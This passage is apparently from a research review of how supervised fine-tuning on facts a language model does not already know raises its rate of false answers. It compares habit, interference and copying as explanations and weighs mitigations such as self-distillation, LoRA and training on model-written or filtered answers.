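Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, came closer to that measurement. They split a set of Wikipedia biographies into known and unknown halves and trained Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 Meta model, on each. When training stopped early, the model trained on known biographies had a FActScore of 58.3, and the one trained on unknown biographies had 55.5. Training until the model had fully learned the data lowered both scores by 8.6 points, so the amount of training mattered about three times as much as whether the facts were known. Mistral-7B showed a similar pattern, with gaps of two to three points. Automatic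 factuality scores are noisy, so gaps this small are hard to trust.

### Well-known and little-known facts

A fact may appear in a model's pre-training data without the model learning it well. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) studied this in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* by training on popular and obscure facts. They used Wikipedia page counts for each subject to estimate roughly how often it appeared in the pre-training data.

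Popular and obscure questions can also differ in their answers, so the researchers ran one experiment that limited both training sets to the same three answers, "USA", "Soccer" and "Actor". For example, "USA" answered a question about the car maker Chrysler in the popular set and one about a place called Robinson in the obscure set. The test used only questions with other answers, so a model that had just learned to repeat the three training answers would fail. Llama 7B scored 44.5% after training on the popular set and 37.4% after training on the obscure set.

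The model had scored 20.1% without any training. Training on obscure facts therefore improved it a lot, probably because it learned the question format, but less than training on popular facts did. Whether obscure facts count as harmful depends on whether they are compared with no training or with popular facts.

The researchers also compared training on the popular half of a dataset with training on all of it. On history questions from MMLU, where they used the model's loss to judge familiarity, Llama 7B scored 61.4% when trained on the more familiar half, 55.6% on the less familiar half and 58.8% on all the data. Adding the less familiar half reduced accuracy even though the researchers had tuned early stopping and other safeguards for each dataset. On PopQA and EntityQuestions, training on the popular half worked about as well as training on the full data, or better. But a random half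 did almost as well as the popular half, which suggests that including some well-known facts can offset much of the damage from training on less-known ones.

Surprisingly, training on popular facts helped most on obscure test questions. In the experiment with identical answers, the two models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions, but the model trained on popular facts did better on the rest. Its advantage therefore can't be explained by the resemblance between its training data and the test alone.

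Researchers can't know exactly which facts appeared in a real model's pre-training, so Ghosal and colleagues also trained a model from scratch on invented facts, some of which appeared far more often than others. The model had seen every fine-tuning fact in pre-training and could recall it in the original format. Fine-tuning on the more frequent facts still gave about 10% better results. The gap shrank with more pre-training, so it seems to matter how firmly a model has learned a fact, as well as whether it has seen it.

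*Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) allows a rough comparison between training on unknown facts and training on false answers. LLaMA-7B scored 33.0% after training on known facts, lower after training on a mixture of known and unknown facts, and lowest after training on unknown facts alone. Shuffling correct answers among questions of the same type, which made many of them false, reduced accuracy from 28.8% to 10.8%. Widespread errors can therefore do severe damage, although no reasonable crowd-written dataset would have so many.

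### Newer and larger models

Several groups have repeated the basic experiment since 2025. Gong and colleagues also used EntityQuestions. With early stopping, Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.3% after training on known facts and 28.3% after training on unknown ones. Early stopping may prevent unknown facts from doing harm, but it doesn't make them as useful as known facts. The gap in scores was somewhat smaller for the version of Llama that Meta had already trained as an assistant.

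The gap nearly disappeared in two situations. When the models trained on EntityQuestions were tested on MMLU, whose questions look very different, the scores were 67.1% and 66.1%. For the assistant version of Mistral-7B, the model trained on unknown facts did slightly better. Gong and colleagues also put a few solved examples in the prompt, some with written reasoning. On EntityQuestions, this reduced the gap for Llama from 12 points to about 2, so the model still had many of the facts it had failed to produce. But they reported whichever set of examples worked best for the model trained on unknown facts, which biases the result towards a small gap. On MMLU, solved examples sometimes widened the gap.

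Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, tested five Meta models with up to 70 billion parameters. They sorted facts into five grades and trained for a single pass. The table shows results for two of the models after training on 1,920 examples from one grade. The average covers test questions from all five grades.

| Training facts | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
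|---|---|---|
| Never answered correctly | 45.5% | 40.8% |
| Correct up to 25% of the time | 52.7% | 51.0% |
| 25% to 50% | 57.5% | 54.9% |
| 50% to 75% | 55.2% | 54.1% |
| More than 75% | 53.9% | 51.8% |

Training on the least-known facts again gave the worst results, and training on partly known facts gave the best. Llama-3-70B, a larger model, was no less vulnerable. On the test questions it had known best, it scored 72.1% after training on the least-known facts and 89.8% after training on the best-known ones. On topics outside the training data, however, its average was almost the same after either training set, at 52.9% and 53.3% respectively.

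Ye and colleagues sorted the facts separately for each model, so the facts that the 70B model never answered correctly may be more obscure than those the 8B model never answered correctly. The table therefore can't show whether the same dataset harms a weaker model more, as the argument implies.

Their results also suggest that the problem can arise without many passes. The gap between the least-known and the partly known facts was already about 8 points after one pass over 240 examples. However, more data worsened results for every grade, so unfamiliar facts don't explain all of the decline.

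Gong and colleagues also report a gap for Llama-3.3-70B, but this comparison is weak. They made familiar questions "unknown" by inserting stray symbols into the names, then tested each model on the type of question it was trained on. The model trained on garbled questions scored 44.7%, compared with 83.1% for the other, partly because its test questions were harder to read.

Two more studies used the grades from Gekhman and colleagues. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that the performance of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model, drops further as the share of unknown facts rises. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) recreates the original experiment with only highly known and unknown facts, and treats the loss in performance as forgetting.

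Training a finished assistant on new facts can also make it refuse to answer less often. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 3,000 unknown facts with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The model learned nearly all of them. But its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell as the number of new facts rose, and it rarely refused to answer afterwards. Training on short, direct answers might reduce refusals even if the model already knew the facts, so it's unclear whether the unknown facts caused the drop in refusals.

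Mixing in known facts had uneven results. With ten new facts, adding ten known facts for each one cut the rate at which other facts fell to a lower grade from 0.245 to 0.158. With a single new fact, the same mix raised that rate from 0.053 to 0.118. The model learned only 48% of the new facts when there were 3,000 of them.

### From one-fact answers to conversations

These studies provide good evidence that training on unfamiliar facts reduces accuracy in short question answering. The effect appears in models from several companies, and the deletion test and the experiment with identical answers rule out the most obvious alternative explanations. The size of the effect in a dataset such as OASST1 is much less certain.

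The amount of training is one difference. Gekhman and colleagues found active harm after many more passes than the 5 to 10 that gave the best results. OpenAI's 16 passes over the InstructGPT demonstrations exceeded that range, although the best number may differ for other models and datasets. The single-pass results from Ye and colleagues suggest that fewer passes would not remove the problem entirely.

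Conversation data also puts many facts in one answer. In the question-answering experiments, each example holds one fact, so researchers can delete an unknown fact without losing anything else. Most OASST1 answers contain at least one claim that Qwen 3 4B doesn't know, so removing those answers would throw away most of the data, including many claims the model knows. A long answer also gives the model more context. Experiments with one-fact answers can't show whether a volunteer's unfamiliar date does less damage when it follows several familiar facts about the same subject, or whether it teaches the model to add a precise detail whenever it knows something about a subject.

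The mixture of tasks also matters. Gekhman and colleagues left out other kinds of instruction because these could have introduced new facts that they couldn't control. In OASST1, factual answers sit beside advice, stories and code, and the base models that Becker and colleagues tested already knew most of the facts. If the equation from the PaLM experiment applied to such a mixture, learning the fifth of the facts that the model didn't know would lower accuracy by about 1.7 points. There is no good reason to expect the same figure for long answers from a different model, but the estimate suggests that the large losses from all-unknown training sets overstate the risk. Becker and colleagues have since directly varied the share of known claims in OASST1 answers.

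## Rival explanations of why new facts lead to false answers

Researchers offer three main explanations for why training a model on unfamiliar facts leads to false answers. Schulman argues that the model learns to answer whether or not it has the relevant knowledge. Another explanation is interference, in which learning new facts damages the model's recall of old ones. The model may also copy a detail from one training answer into its answer to a question about something similar.

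The right remedy depends on the cause. The table shows roughly what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause.

| | Habit | Interference | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model lose facts it knew? | Not necessarily; the extra errors come on questions it could never answer | Yes, especially facts similar to the new ones | Yes, where a training answer covers a similar subject |
| Do refusals in the data help? | Yes, if they match the gaps in the model's knowledge | Only where they replace new facts | Only where they replace answers the model would copy |
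| Does it help to limit changes to the model? | Not much, if the model can still learn to answer every question | Yes, if old answers stay the same | Yes, if the model absorbs less of the training text |

### New facts that resemble old ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues test whether habit or interference better explains the false answers. They also consider limited capacity, meaning that new facts replace old ones because the model has no room for both.

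Researchers trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it did not know. After one or two passes through the data, the model correctly answered 93% of a separate set of questions about well-known facts. Its accuracy on these questions fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. A model trained only on known facts finished at 95.8%.

To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues invented up to a million places and taught the model which country each was in. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". In both cases, the model learned every invented fact. With a million facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on known places by 39 percentage points, while the random identifiers lowered it by at most 4.

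The researchers also made partly realistic names and taught the model 10,000 facts with each type of name. Before training, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of the invented names were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction.

| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known places |
|---|---|---|
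| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced with random ones | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced with a random one | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Pieces of real names only | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

If the model had run out of capacity, the random identifiers should have done as much damage as the realistic names. The result is good evidence for interference, at least in short answers about places.

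Kaplan and colleagues also see this result as evidence against the habit explanation, because training with either kind of name taught the model to answer questions about unfamiliar places. This argument is less convincing because they tested only questions that the model could answer before training, whereas Schulman's argument is mainly about questions it can't answer. A model can also easily distinguish a random identifier from a city name, so it could learn to guess about one without guessing about the other.

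### How learning one answer changes another

Ren and Sutherland (2024) describe how training on one example affects a model's answer to a different question. As *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates their result, one small training step on question *x* with answer *y* changes the log probabilities of the possible answers to question *x*′ by approximately:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\,A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x,y)$$

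The learning rate η sets the size of the step. *G* describes the change needed on the first question, which is to raise the score of the target answer and lower the others. *K* measures how much a parameter update on the first question also changes the model's output on the second. *A* keeps the probabilities adding up to one. The formula applies directly to a single token, such as the first token of an answer, but long answers are more complicated.

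Suppose a model gives Italy three times the probability of Greece as the location of Milan. For Bergadena, it gives Italy a probability of 0.3 and Greece 0.1, and the target answer is "Greece". Training then raises the score for Greece by 0.9 and lowers the score for Italy by 0.3. If the scores for Milan change by the same amounts, the odds of Italy against Greece fall from 3 to 1 to 3*e*^−1.2, or about 0.9 to 1, making Greece the more likely answer. If they change by only a tenth as much, the odds are still about 2.7 to 1. Real training takes many small steps, but the example shows how a new fact can change an old answer.

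Kaplan and colleagues reach a similar result by treating the model as a memory that links each subject to an answer. In their approximation, the chance of forgetting a fact depends on:

$$\Pr[\text{forget}] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right)$$

Here *m* is the correct answer's lead over its closest rival before training, *S* is the total squared overlap between this subject and all the new ones, and *d* is the number of dimensions in the representation. The function *g* is decreasing, so a fact with a large lead is safer, and a fact that resembles many new ones is at greater risk. The researchers use the formula to predict which facts will be most affected, not how many the model will lose.

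As the formula implies, accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less securely than on well-known ones. On facts that the model produced only with some prompts, it fell from about 64% to 43%. The content of the new answers made little difference, since pairing realistic place names with random labels instead of real countries caused a similar loss.

### Limiting how much the model may change

Interference suggests a way to learn new facts while protecting old ones. Kaplan and colleagues tested self-distillation, in which a model's own earlier version acts as its teacher. They first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and saved a copy. They then trained it on the full mixture with this loss:

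$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\frac{\tau^2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p^{\tau}_{\text{copy},j}\,\|\,p^{\tau}_{\theta,j}\right)$$

The first term is the usual SFT loss. The second uses KL divergence to compare the probabilities that the saved copy and the current model give to possible next tokens at each of *n* positions. The divergence is zero when the probabilities match and grows as they move apart. The weight λ was 1. The temperature τ, which controls how much the comparison concentrates on the most probable tokens, was 0.5.

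Other methods freeze some of the model's layers so that training changes only the rest. One test trained only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and another trained only the feed-forward layers, where earlier research has found stored facts.

In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the added parameters form a correction to each original weight matrix *W*:

$$W' = W + BA$$

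*B* is tall and narrow, and *A* is short and wide, so they contain far fewer numbers than *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning can adjust about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, so LoRA adjusts only 65,536 numbers.

| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on separate known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
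| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Full fine-tuning on known facts only | None included | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers protected old facts because the model learned almost none of the new ones. This could suit developers who want a model to respond like an assistant without learning new facts. But in an appendix on two larger models, Kaplan and colleagues write that training the whole attention block was not enough to prevent forgetting, so the method may not work for larger models.

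Self-distillation is better evidence about the cause, because the model learned nearly as many new facts as with full fine-tuning but lost only about 2 points from its peak, compared with 15. Its internal representations of known places also moved less. In a separate test, comparing the model with the copy on only the copy's 76 most probable tokens at each position worked almost as well as comparing them on all tokens, while 76 random tokens did not help. The benefit therefore comes from preserving the model's preferences among likely answers rather than from small parameter changes in general.

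The researchers also tried these methods on 15,000 examples from Alpaca. With ordinary SFT, accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below the best that any run reached, compared with 1.7 points for self-distillation and 0.9 for training only the attention layers. The results are encouraging, but the test had only 229 questions, so the gap between SFT and self-distillation is about 13 answers.

Avoiding new facts altogether also has a drawback. Training only on well-known facts reduced accuracy on weakly known ones from roughly 16% to less than 5%. The model may have become better at producing facts it could already recall easily and worse at producing the rest.

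### Which questions suffer

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues looked more closely at where the errors appear. Their Biography-Reasoning dataset gives 3,000 invented people a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. Because these people are invented, the researchers could control which facts about them Qwen 2.5 1.5B had learned.

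The researchers continued the model's pre-training on biographies of 2,000 of these people and left the other 1,000 unknown to the model. Half of the known people appeared in the fine-tuning questions, and the other half only in the tests. The comparison model was fine-tuned on questions about known people. In each of four other versions, unknown people replaced the known ones for one kind of question, such as birth years.

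| Kind of question changed | Accuracy with known people | Accuracy with unknown people | Accuracy on real-world questions with unknown people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% | 16.8% |
| Field of study | 51.9% | 24.4% | 16.5% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% | 14.3% |

The comparison model scored 19.9% on the real-world questions. Scores on the three kinds of biography question that still used known people fell by no more than about 3 points. The problem also occurred in larger models. After a single pass, Qwen 2.5 32B's performance on the affected kind of question was 74% lower than the comparison model's.

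When the researchers kept some known examples of the same kind, accuracy declined slowly at first as the share of unknown people rose, but when they removed those examples, even a small number of unknown people severely reduced accuracy. This is fairly good news for OASST1, since most of its knowledge-dependent claims are known to the models that Becker and colleagues tested. But a narrow subject in which nearly every fact is new could still reduce accuracy.

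Dang and colleagues also tested 12 reasoning tasks, such as finding the tenth anniversary of someone's death. Training on that task with unknown people lowered accuracy on it from 67.7% to 9.1%. Accuracy on the other reasoning tasks changed little on average. It fell more on simple factual questions, which involved no reasoning but shared more words with the anniversary task.

The researchers rewrote the reasoning questions to separate wording from meaning. When they changed the meaning but kept nearly all the words, for example by replacing "odd" with "even", performance fell by 16.6%. When they kept the meaning but changed most of the words, it fell by only 6.7%. The damage therefore spread mainly through similar wording.

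This may also help explain the result for Bergadena. Its name shares pieces of text with real place names, so Kaplan and colleagues can't fully separate similar spelling from similar meaning.

Dang and colleagues measured attention to the person's name just as the model began to state the fact. Attention determines how much each earlier word contributes to the next one. As the share of unknown people increased, both attention to the name and accuracy fell. A model that gives less weight to the name relies more on the rest of the question, which may indicate that the answer is a year but not which year.

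This resembles the blind guessing that Kang and colleagues describe. It also connects the habit and interference explanations, because a model that learns to answer from the form of a question may stop retrieving facts it still has.

The researchers tested the connection by penalising changes in the attention layers' output. The model still learned the training answers, and it lost less accuracy on the affected questions and on real-world ones. But attention to names on the real-world questions fell further, even as accuracy improved. Weaker attention to names probably contributes to the errors but can't fully explain them.

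### Lost facts and facts out of reach

A model that fails a question it used to answer may have lost the fact, or may still store it but be unable to recall it. Dang and colleagues offer evidence for the second explanation. They trained a model on examples about people it didn't know, then on examples about people it knew, which made up the final 20% of the data. Its accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on people it knew. Shuffling the same examples together led to lower accuracy.

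The people in the test did not appear in the final batch, so it could not have retaught the model facts about them. The method also helped with kinds of question that the batch left out. The model must therefore have kept many of the facts it was failing to produce. Kaplan and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the forgetting they measured may reflect damaged recall rather than lost facts.

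In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured storage and recall separately in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the text that precedes a fact and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task. To test recall, they asked four questions without that text, two in the fact's original direction and two in reverse. The model had to pass all four.

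The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro from 2025, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without step-by-step reasoning, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. Models designed for reasoning used it to recover 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had missed, but at most 20% of the facts they had not stored.

The gap between storage and recall depends partly on the scoring, because a model needed to pass only one storage test but all four recall tests. The comparison between rare and popular facts is more convincing because both were scored on the same tests. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% from the most-visited ones. Among the stored facts, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones.

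Smaller models are more likely to have never stored a fact. In Gemma 3, a family of open Google models, the 1-billion-parameter model failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter model. When a small model can't produce a claim, the claim is therefore often new to it, whereas a much stronger model may have stored the claim but be unable to recall it. Supervised fine-tuning might affect these cases differently, since it could help the stronger model recall a fact it has already stored.

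Calderon and colleagues mention new facts in later training as one possible cause of poor recall. Their test of finished assistants can't confirm this, because it doesn't compare each assistant with its base model.

Other tests can find facts that ordinary questions miss. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports cases in which a model ranks the correct answer above every incorrect one but never produces it in 1,000 attempts. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gives a model the first token of an answer and tests whether it can complete the answer. Running such tests before and after SFT would help show whether training erased a fact or made it harder to retrieve.

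### Details copied from training answers

*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) studied longer answers from Llama 2 7B. When asked what causes the northern lights, the model, after full fine-tuning on Dolly, gave true information about where to see them instead. It had reworded a Dolly answer to a different question.

Details that a fine-tuned model copies from its training examples can also be false in a new answer. When one model was asked about the largest and shortest English words, some of its answer came from training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom.

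Four expert reviewers marked false or unhelpful phrases in the answers, and a text search found about 72% of those phrases in the training data. The reviewers then read the training examples to decide whether the model had borrowed from one about a similar concept. They judged that fully fine-tuned models trained on Dolly or LIMA had done so in 87% of 1,000 phrases, compared with 13.9% of 500 phrases for models trained with LoRA.

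These figures don't prove that copying caused 87% of the errors, because common phrases can appear in a large dataset by chance. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that tracing an answer to its source is difficult, and a keyword from the faulty answer appeared in the suspected source only 61.6% of the time. To measure chance matches, reviewers would also need to trace correct phrases in the same way.

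The reviewers also reworded questions to remove the suspected link. In one case, the model correctly answered a question about who created something after they changed the wording to use "credited". Other rewordings failed. Retraining the model without the suspected training answer would be a stronger test.

If copying is the cause, a training answer can make a model less accurate even when the answer is true and the model already knows everything in it. The one about where to see the northern lights, for example, could be a good answer to its own question. Ghosh and colleagues found the problem in every dataset they examined, regardless of quality. But in the short-answer experiments, training on well-known facts caused little loss of accuracy on other well-known facts, so copying familiar material probably matters more in long answers.

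Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning helps to explain why new facts lead to false answers. LoRA mostly changed words that begin a sentence or set its tone, such as "However" and "typically", and left the rest close to what the base model would have written. Full fine-tuning changed words throughout the answer. GPT-4 also rated models trained with LoRA on 1,000 examples as more factual than fully fine-tuned models trained on 326,000. That comparison changes both the method and the amount of data, so the higher ratings can't be attributed to LoRA alone.

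LoRA protected known facts much less in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, which trained the model until it had learned about 95% of 8,000 unknown facts, than in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, which trained for three passes. LoRA probably helps most when it keeps the model from learning much new material. With enough training, a model using LoRA can still learn new facts and get worse at recalling old ones.

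### Whether the explanations can hold together

The three explanations partly concern different stages of the same error. If a model learns that Bergadena is in Greece and then places Milan there too, interference explains why it lost "Italy", and copying explains where "Greece" came from. Habit explains why it gives an answer instead of saying it is unsure. The formula from Ren and Sutherland covers both the loss and the copying, because training on one answer can lower the probability of the correct answer to another question while raising that of an incorrect one.

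The trivia experiment by Kang and colleagues still provides separate evidence for the habit explanation. Refusals in the training data taught the model when to decline only if they matched the gaps in its knowledge, which interference alone doesn't predict.

Training on long answers may also teach a model to keep adding detail after it has run out of facts. Ghosh and colleagues saw this in Llama 2 7B after training it on LIMA's detailed answers. When they had GPT-4 shorten those answers before training, the resulting model was more factual and helpful, though its answers had less depth.

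Gekhman and colleagues replaced answers the model didn't know with "I don't know". This can't separate habit from interference, because it teaches the model to decline and also removes the new facts that could interfere with old ones. A cleaner experiment would keep all the new facts and add refusals on other questions that the model can't answer. The model should then guess less often if habit causes the guessing, and it should still lose facts it knew if interference causes the forgetting.

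Another explanation is that human answers cause forgetting because people write differently from the model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue this in *MIXSD* about answers from people and other external sources. If they are right, a volunteer's answer could damage a model's abilities even when the model knows every fact in it. The short-answer experiments can't settle this, because a one-word answer such as "Italy" leaves almost no room for a writer's style.

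## Training on human answers compared with other sources of answers

The writer of a conversational answer chooses its facts, length and wording, and any of these may affect a model trained on it. The most direct way to measure the effect of human answers is to keep the prompts the same and change the source of the answers. Lin and colleagues did this with OASST1, after a pilot that used no human-written target answers.

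### Biographies written from memory and with Wikipedia

For the pilot, Lin and colleagues had Llama 2 7B write ten biographies of each of 495 people. It wrote one set with ten Wikipedia passages in the prompt and one set without them. They then fine-tuned the same base model on each set and tested the resulting models on biographies of 183 other people.

| Model | FActScore | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography |
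|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model, with Wikipedia passages | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Trained on biographies written from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Trained on biographies written with passages | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |

The passages made the base model much more accurate, but training on the text it wrote with them produced the least accurate model of the four. Lin and colleagues think this text contained facts the model hadn't learned, so training on it taught the model to supply unfamiliar details. The gap between the two trained models is only 2.2 points, or about two false claims per biography, so part of it could be chance. Almost half of the claims in the text written with passages also failed the check on the test people.

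Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, gave a clearer result. When the researchers marked biographies written with passages as preferred over those written from the model's memory, FActScore fell to 23.5, with 34.9 false claims and 12.7 correct ones per biography. When both biographies came from the model's memory and an automatic fact-checker picked the more accurate one, FActScore rose to 41.6.

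A gap of 18 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Length doesn't explain it either, because the model trained to prefer the passage-based text wrote fewer correct claims and many more false ones. DPO trains a model to produce more of whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones, which here probably included precise details the model could not have recalled.

### Replacing the OASST1 answers

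The main trial used Llama 2 70B and 3,200 OASST1 prompts. One version of the model trained on the top-ranked human answer to each prompt. Another trained on answers the base model wrote, ten for each prompt, after it was shown the five most similar prompts in the dataset with their human answers. These examples showed the model how a volunteer would reply, but it had to supply most of the facts itself. A third version trained on the model's own answers to the 1,013 factual prompts and human answers to the other 2,187.

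Lin and colleagues tested the models on prompts about the same 183 people, 241 factual prompts from AlpacaEval (a general test of instruction following), and 141 prompts from FAVA (a collection that draws on several sources, including OASST1). Each cell gives the FActScore, followed by the average numbers of correct and false claims.

| Test | Base model, before training | Trained on human answers | Trained on its own answers | Trained on the mixture |
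|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 53.1 (15.3 / 13.5) | 44.7 (21.1 / 26.8) | 48.5 (19.6 / 20.6) | 49.5 (19.9 / 19.5) |
| AlpacaEval, factual prompts | Not tested | 38.6 (16.7 / 29.0) | 42.0 (17.5 / 28.4) | 41.4 (18.3 / 27.7) |
| FAVA | Not tested | 54.4 (21.2 / 25.8) | 53.3 (18.3 / 24.2) | 54.2 (19.3 / 22.4) |

Lin and colleagues infer that training on human answers makes a model follow instructions better but also state more falsehoods. The evidence that it follows instructions better is thin. An automatic judge preferred the human-trained model to the one trained on its own text in 51.9% of 805 comparisons, a difference that could be due to chance.

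The second half rests mainly on the biographies, where FActScore fell from 53.1 to 44.7 after training on human answers. But the biographies also became much longer, going from an average of 28.8 claims each to 47.9. Each had on average 5.8 more correct claims and 13.3 more false ones. If a model tends to start with the facts it is most likely to get right, any training that makes its answers longer will lower its FActScore, even if the model is no more likely to guess at a given fact.

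The base model's prompt also included five sample biographies, which would have influenced the length of its output, while the trained models' prompts included none. The model trained on its own text fell to 48.5, so more than half of the 8.4-point drop occurred without any human-written target answers.

Comparing the trained models with one another avoids the difference in prompts. In its biographies, the mixture-trained model made 8.5 fewer claims than the human-trained model, and 7.3 of the missing claims were false. If it had left out claims at random, we would expect only about 4.8 to be false. So length probably doesn't explain the whole difference, although a model that stops early may leave out its least reliable claims.

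The AlpacaEval results come closer to a fair test because all three trained models made about 46 claims per answer. The model trained on its own answers scored 3.4 points higher than the one trained on human answers, and the model trained on the mixture scored 2.8 points higher. These are small improvements, amounting to 0.6 to 1.3 fewer false claims per answer. On FAVA, the human-trained model had the highest FActScore by a fraction of a point.

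Some of the benefit remained when the factual training data included human answers. In another test, Lin and colleagues trained the model equally often on human answers and its own answers for every prompt, without sorting the prompts. The model scored 48.4 on biographies, 3.7 points higher than with human answers alone, compared with a 4.8-point gain for the sorted mixture.

The cause of the gains is harder to determine. Nobody checked whether the human answers were true or whether Llama 2 70B had already learned the claims in them. If the volunteers made many factual errors, that alone could explain why replacing their answers helped. The human and model-written answers also differed in style, and the model was trained on ten of its own answers to each prompt but only one from a volunteer. A later trial in 2026 found no gain from the method.

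The choice of answers may still matter after further training for helpfulness. Lin and colleagues applied DPO with preferences about how well an answer followed the instruction. The model first fine-tuned on human answers then scored 42.3 on biographies, and the one first fine-tuned on the mixture scored 46.3. Both wrote longer biographies than before DPO, with more correct claims and more false ones.

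### Controlling length and wording

Newman and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, controlled the length of the training answers. They used Mistral 7B Instruct, Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat, which each have about seven billion parameters. All three had already been trained as assistants, so the results concern further training rather than turning a base model into an assistant.

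The models had to write biographies, summarise the plots of books and films, and explain medical terms. For each subject, the researchers took a reference text from Wikipedia and ten texts written by the model. They split every text into claims, removed some of them, and had another model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, join the rest into a paragraph. This gave the reference text and the model's own texts a similar style, which removes one of the differences that complicate the OASST1 trial.

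To decide which claims to keep, the researchers used two filters. The evidence filter kept a claim if an automatic checker judged that the Wikipedia page supported it. The other filter used signals inside the model. To equalise length, they counted how many claims remained in each of four versions and kept only the smallest number:

$$p = \min(n_{\text{ref, evidence}},\; n_{\text{ref, internal}},\; n_{\text{own, evidence}},\; n_{\text{own, internal}})$$

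Suppose the reference text about a painter contains 20 claims and the internal filter accepts nine of them. In the model's own text, the evidence supports 14 claims and the internal filter accepts eight. Every version would then keep eight claims. Another version kept *p* claims from the model's own text at random, so it was shorter but otherwise unfiltered.

The table gives the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supported in answers about new subjects.

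| Test | Before this training | Reference text | Own text, unfiltered | Own text, evidence filter | Own text, internal filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, Mistral | 29.6 | 54.9 | 53.4 | 69.5 | 76.6 |
| Biographies, Gemma | 25.5 | 36.2 | 43.3 | 57.8 | 62.1 |
| Biographies, Llama 2 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 42.2 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| Plots, Mistral | 13.6 | 34.4 | 52.1 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| Plots, Gemma | 28.7 | 21.4 | 34.5 | 50.9 | 52.3 |
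| Plots, Llama 2 | 47.4 | 25.8 | 50.5 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| Medical terms, Mistral | 34.6 | 56.8 | 41.1 | 60.9 | 68.8 |
| Medical terms, Gemma | 43.6 | 44.1 | 47.9 | 54.6 | 60.7 |
| Medical terms, Llama 2 | 33.2 | 48.9 | 41.2 | 57.9 | 65.1 |

Shortening the training answers can by itself greatly increase the share of a model's claims that are accurate. Mistral originally made 63.1 claims in a typical biography, and Wikipedia supported 29.6% of them. After training on randomly shortened versions of its own text, it made 12.5 claims, and Wikipedia supported 53.4%. That text could not have taught it new facts about the test subjects, and nobody had removed the errors. The model also declined to answer 28.5% of the time, up from 1.2%, so part of the gain may come from avoiding obscure people.

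Training on the reference text beat training on the model's own unfiltered text in three of the nine tests. The margin was 1.5 points for Mistral on biographies, but on medical terms it was 15.7 points for Mistral and 7.7 for Llama 2. The prompts about medical terms asked for an expert-level paragraph with numerical details, which can lead a small model to make up figures. A model's own text is therefore not always the better choice, especially when it contains many mistakes.

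Comparing the reference text with the model's own text that passed the evidence filter best isolates the effect of unfamiliar facts. Wikipedia should support the claims in both texts, which have similar wording and the same number of claims. The model's own text did better in all nine tests, by 4 to 33 points. This extends Gekhman and colleagues' finding on single facts to longer answers.

The comparison still has two weaknesses. The researchers kept the first claims from each reference text but the best-supported claims from the model's own text, and the best-supported claims may be simpler. They also trained on the reference text for ten times as many steps, because they had one reference text per subject but ten texts written by the model. In experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, the harm from unfamiliar facts grew with repeated training, so the extra steps could have widened the gap.

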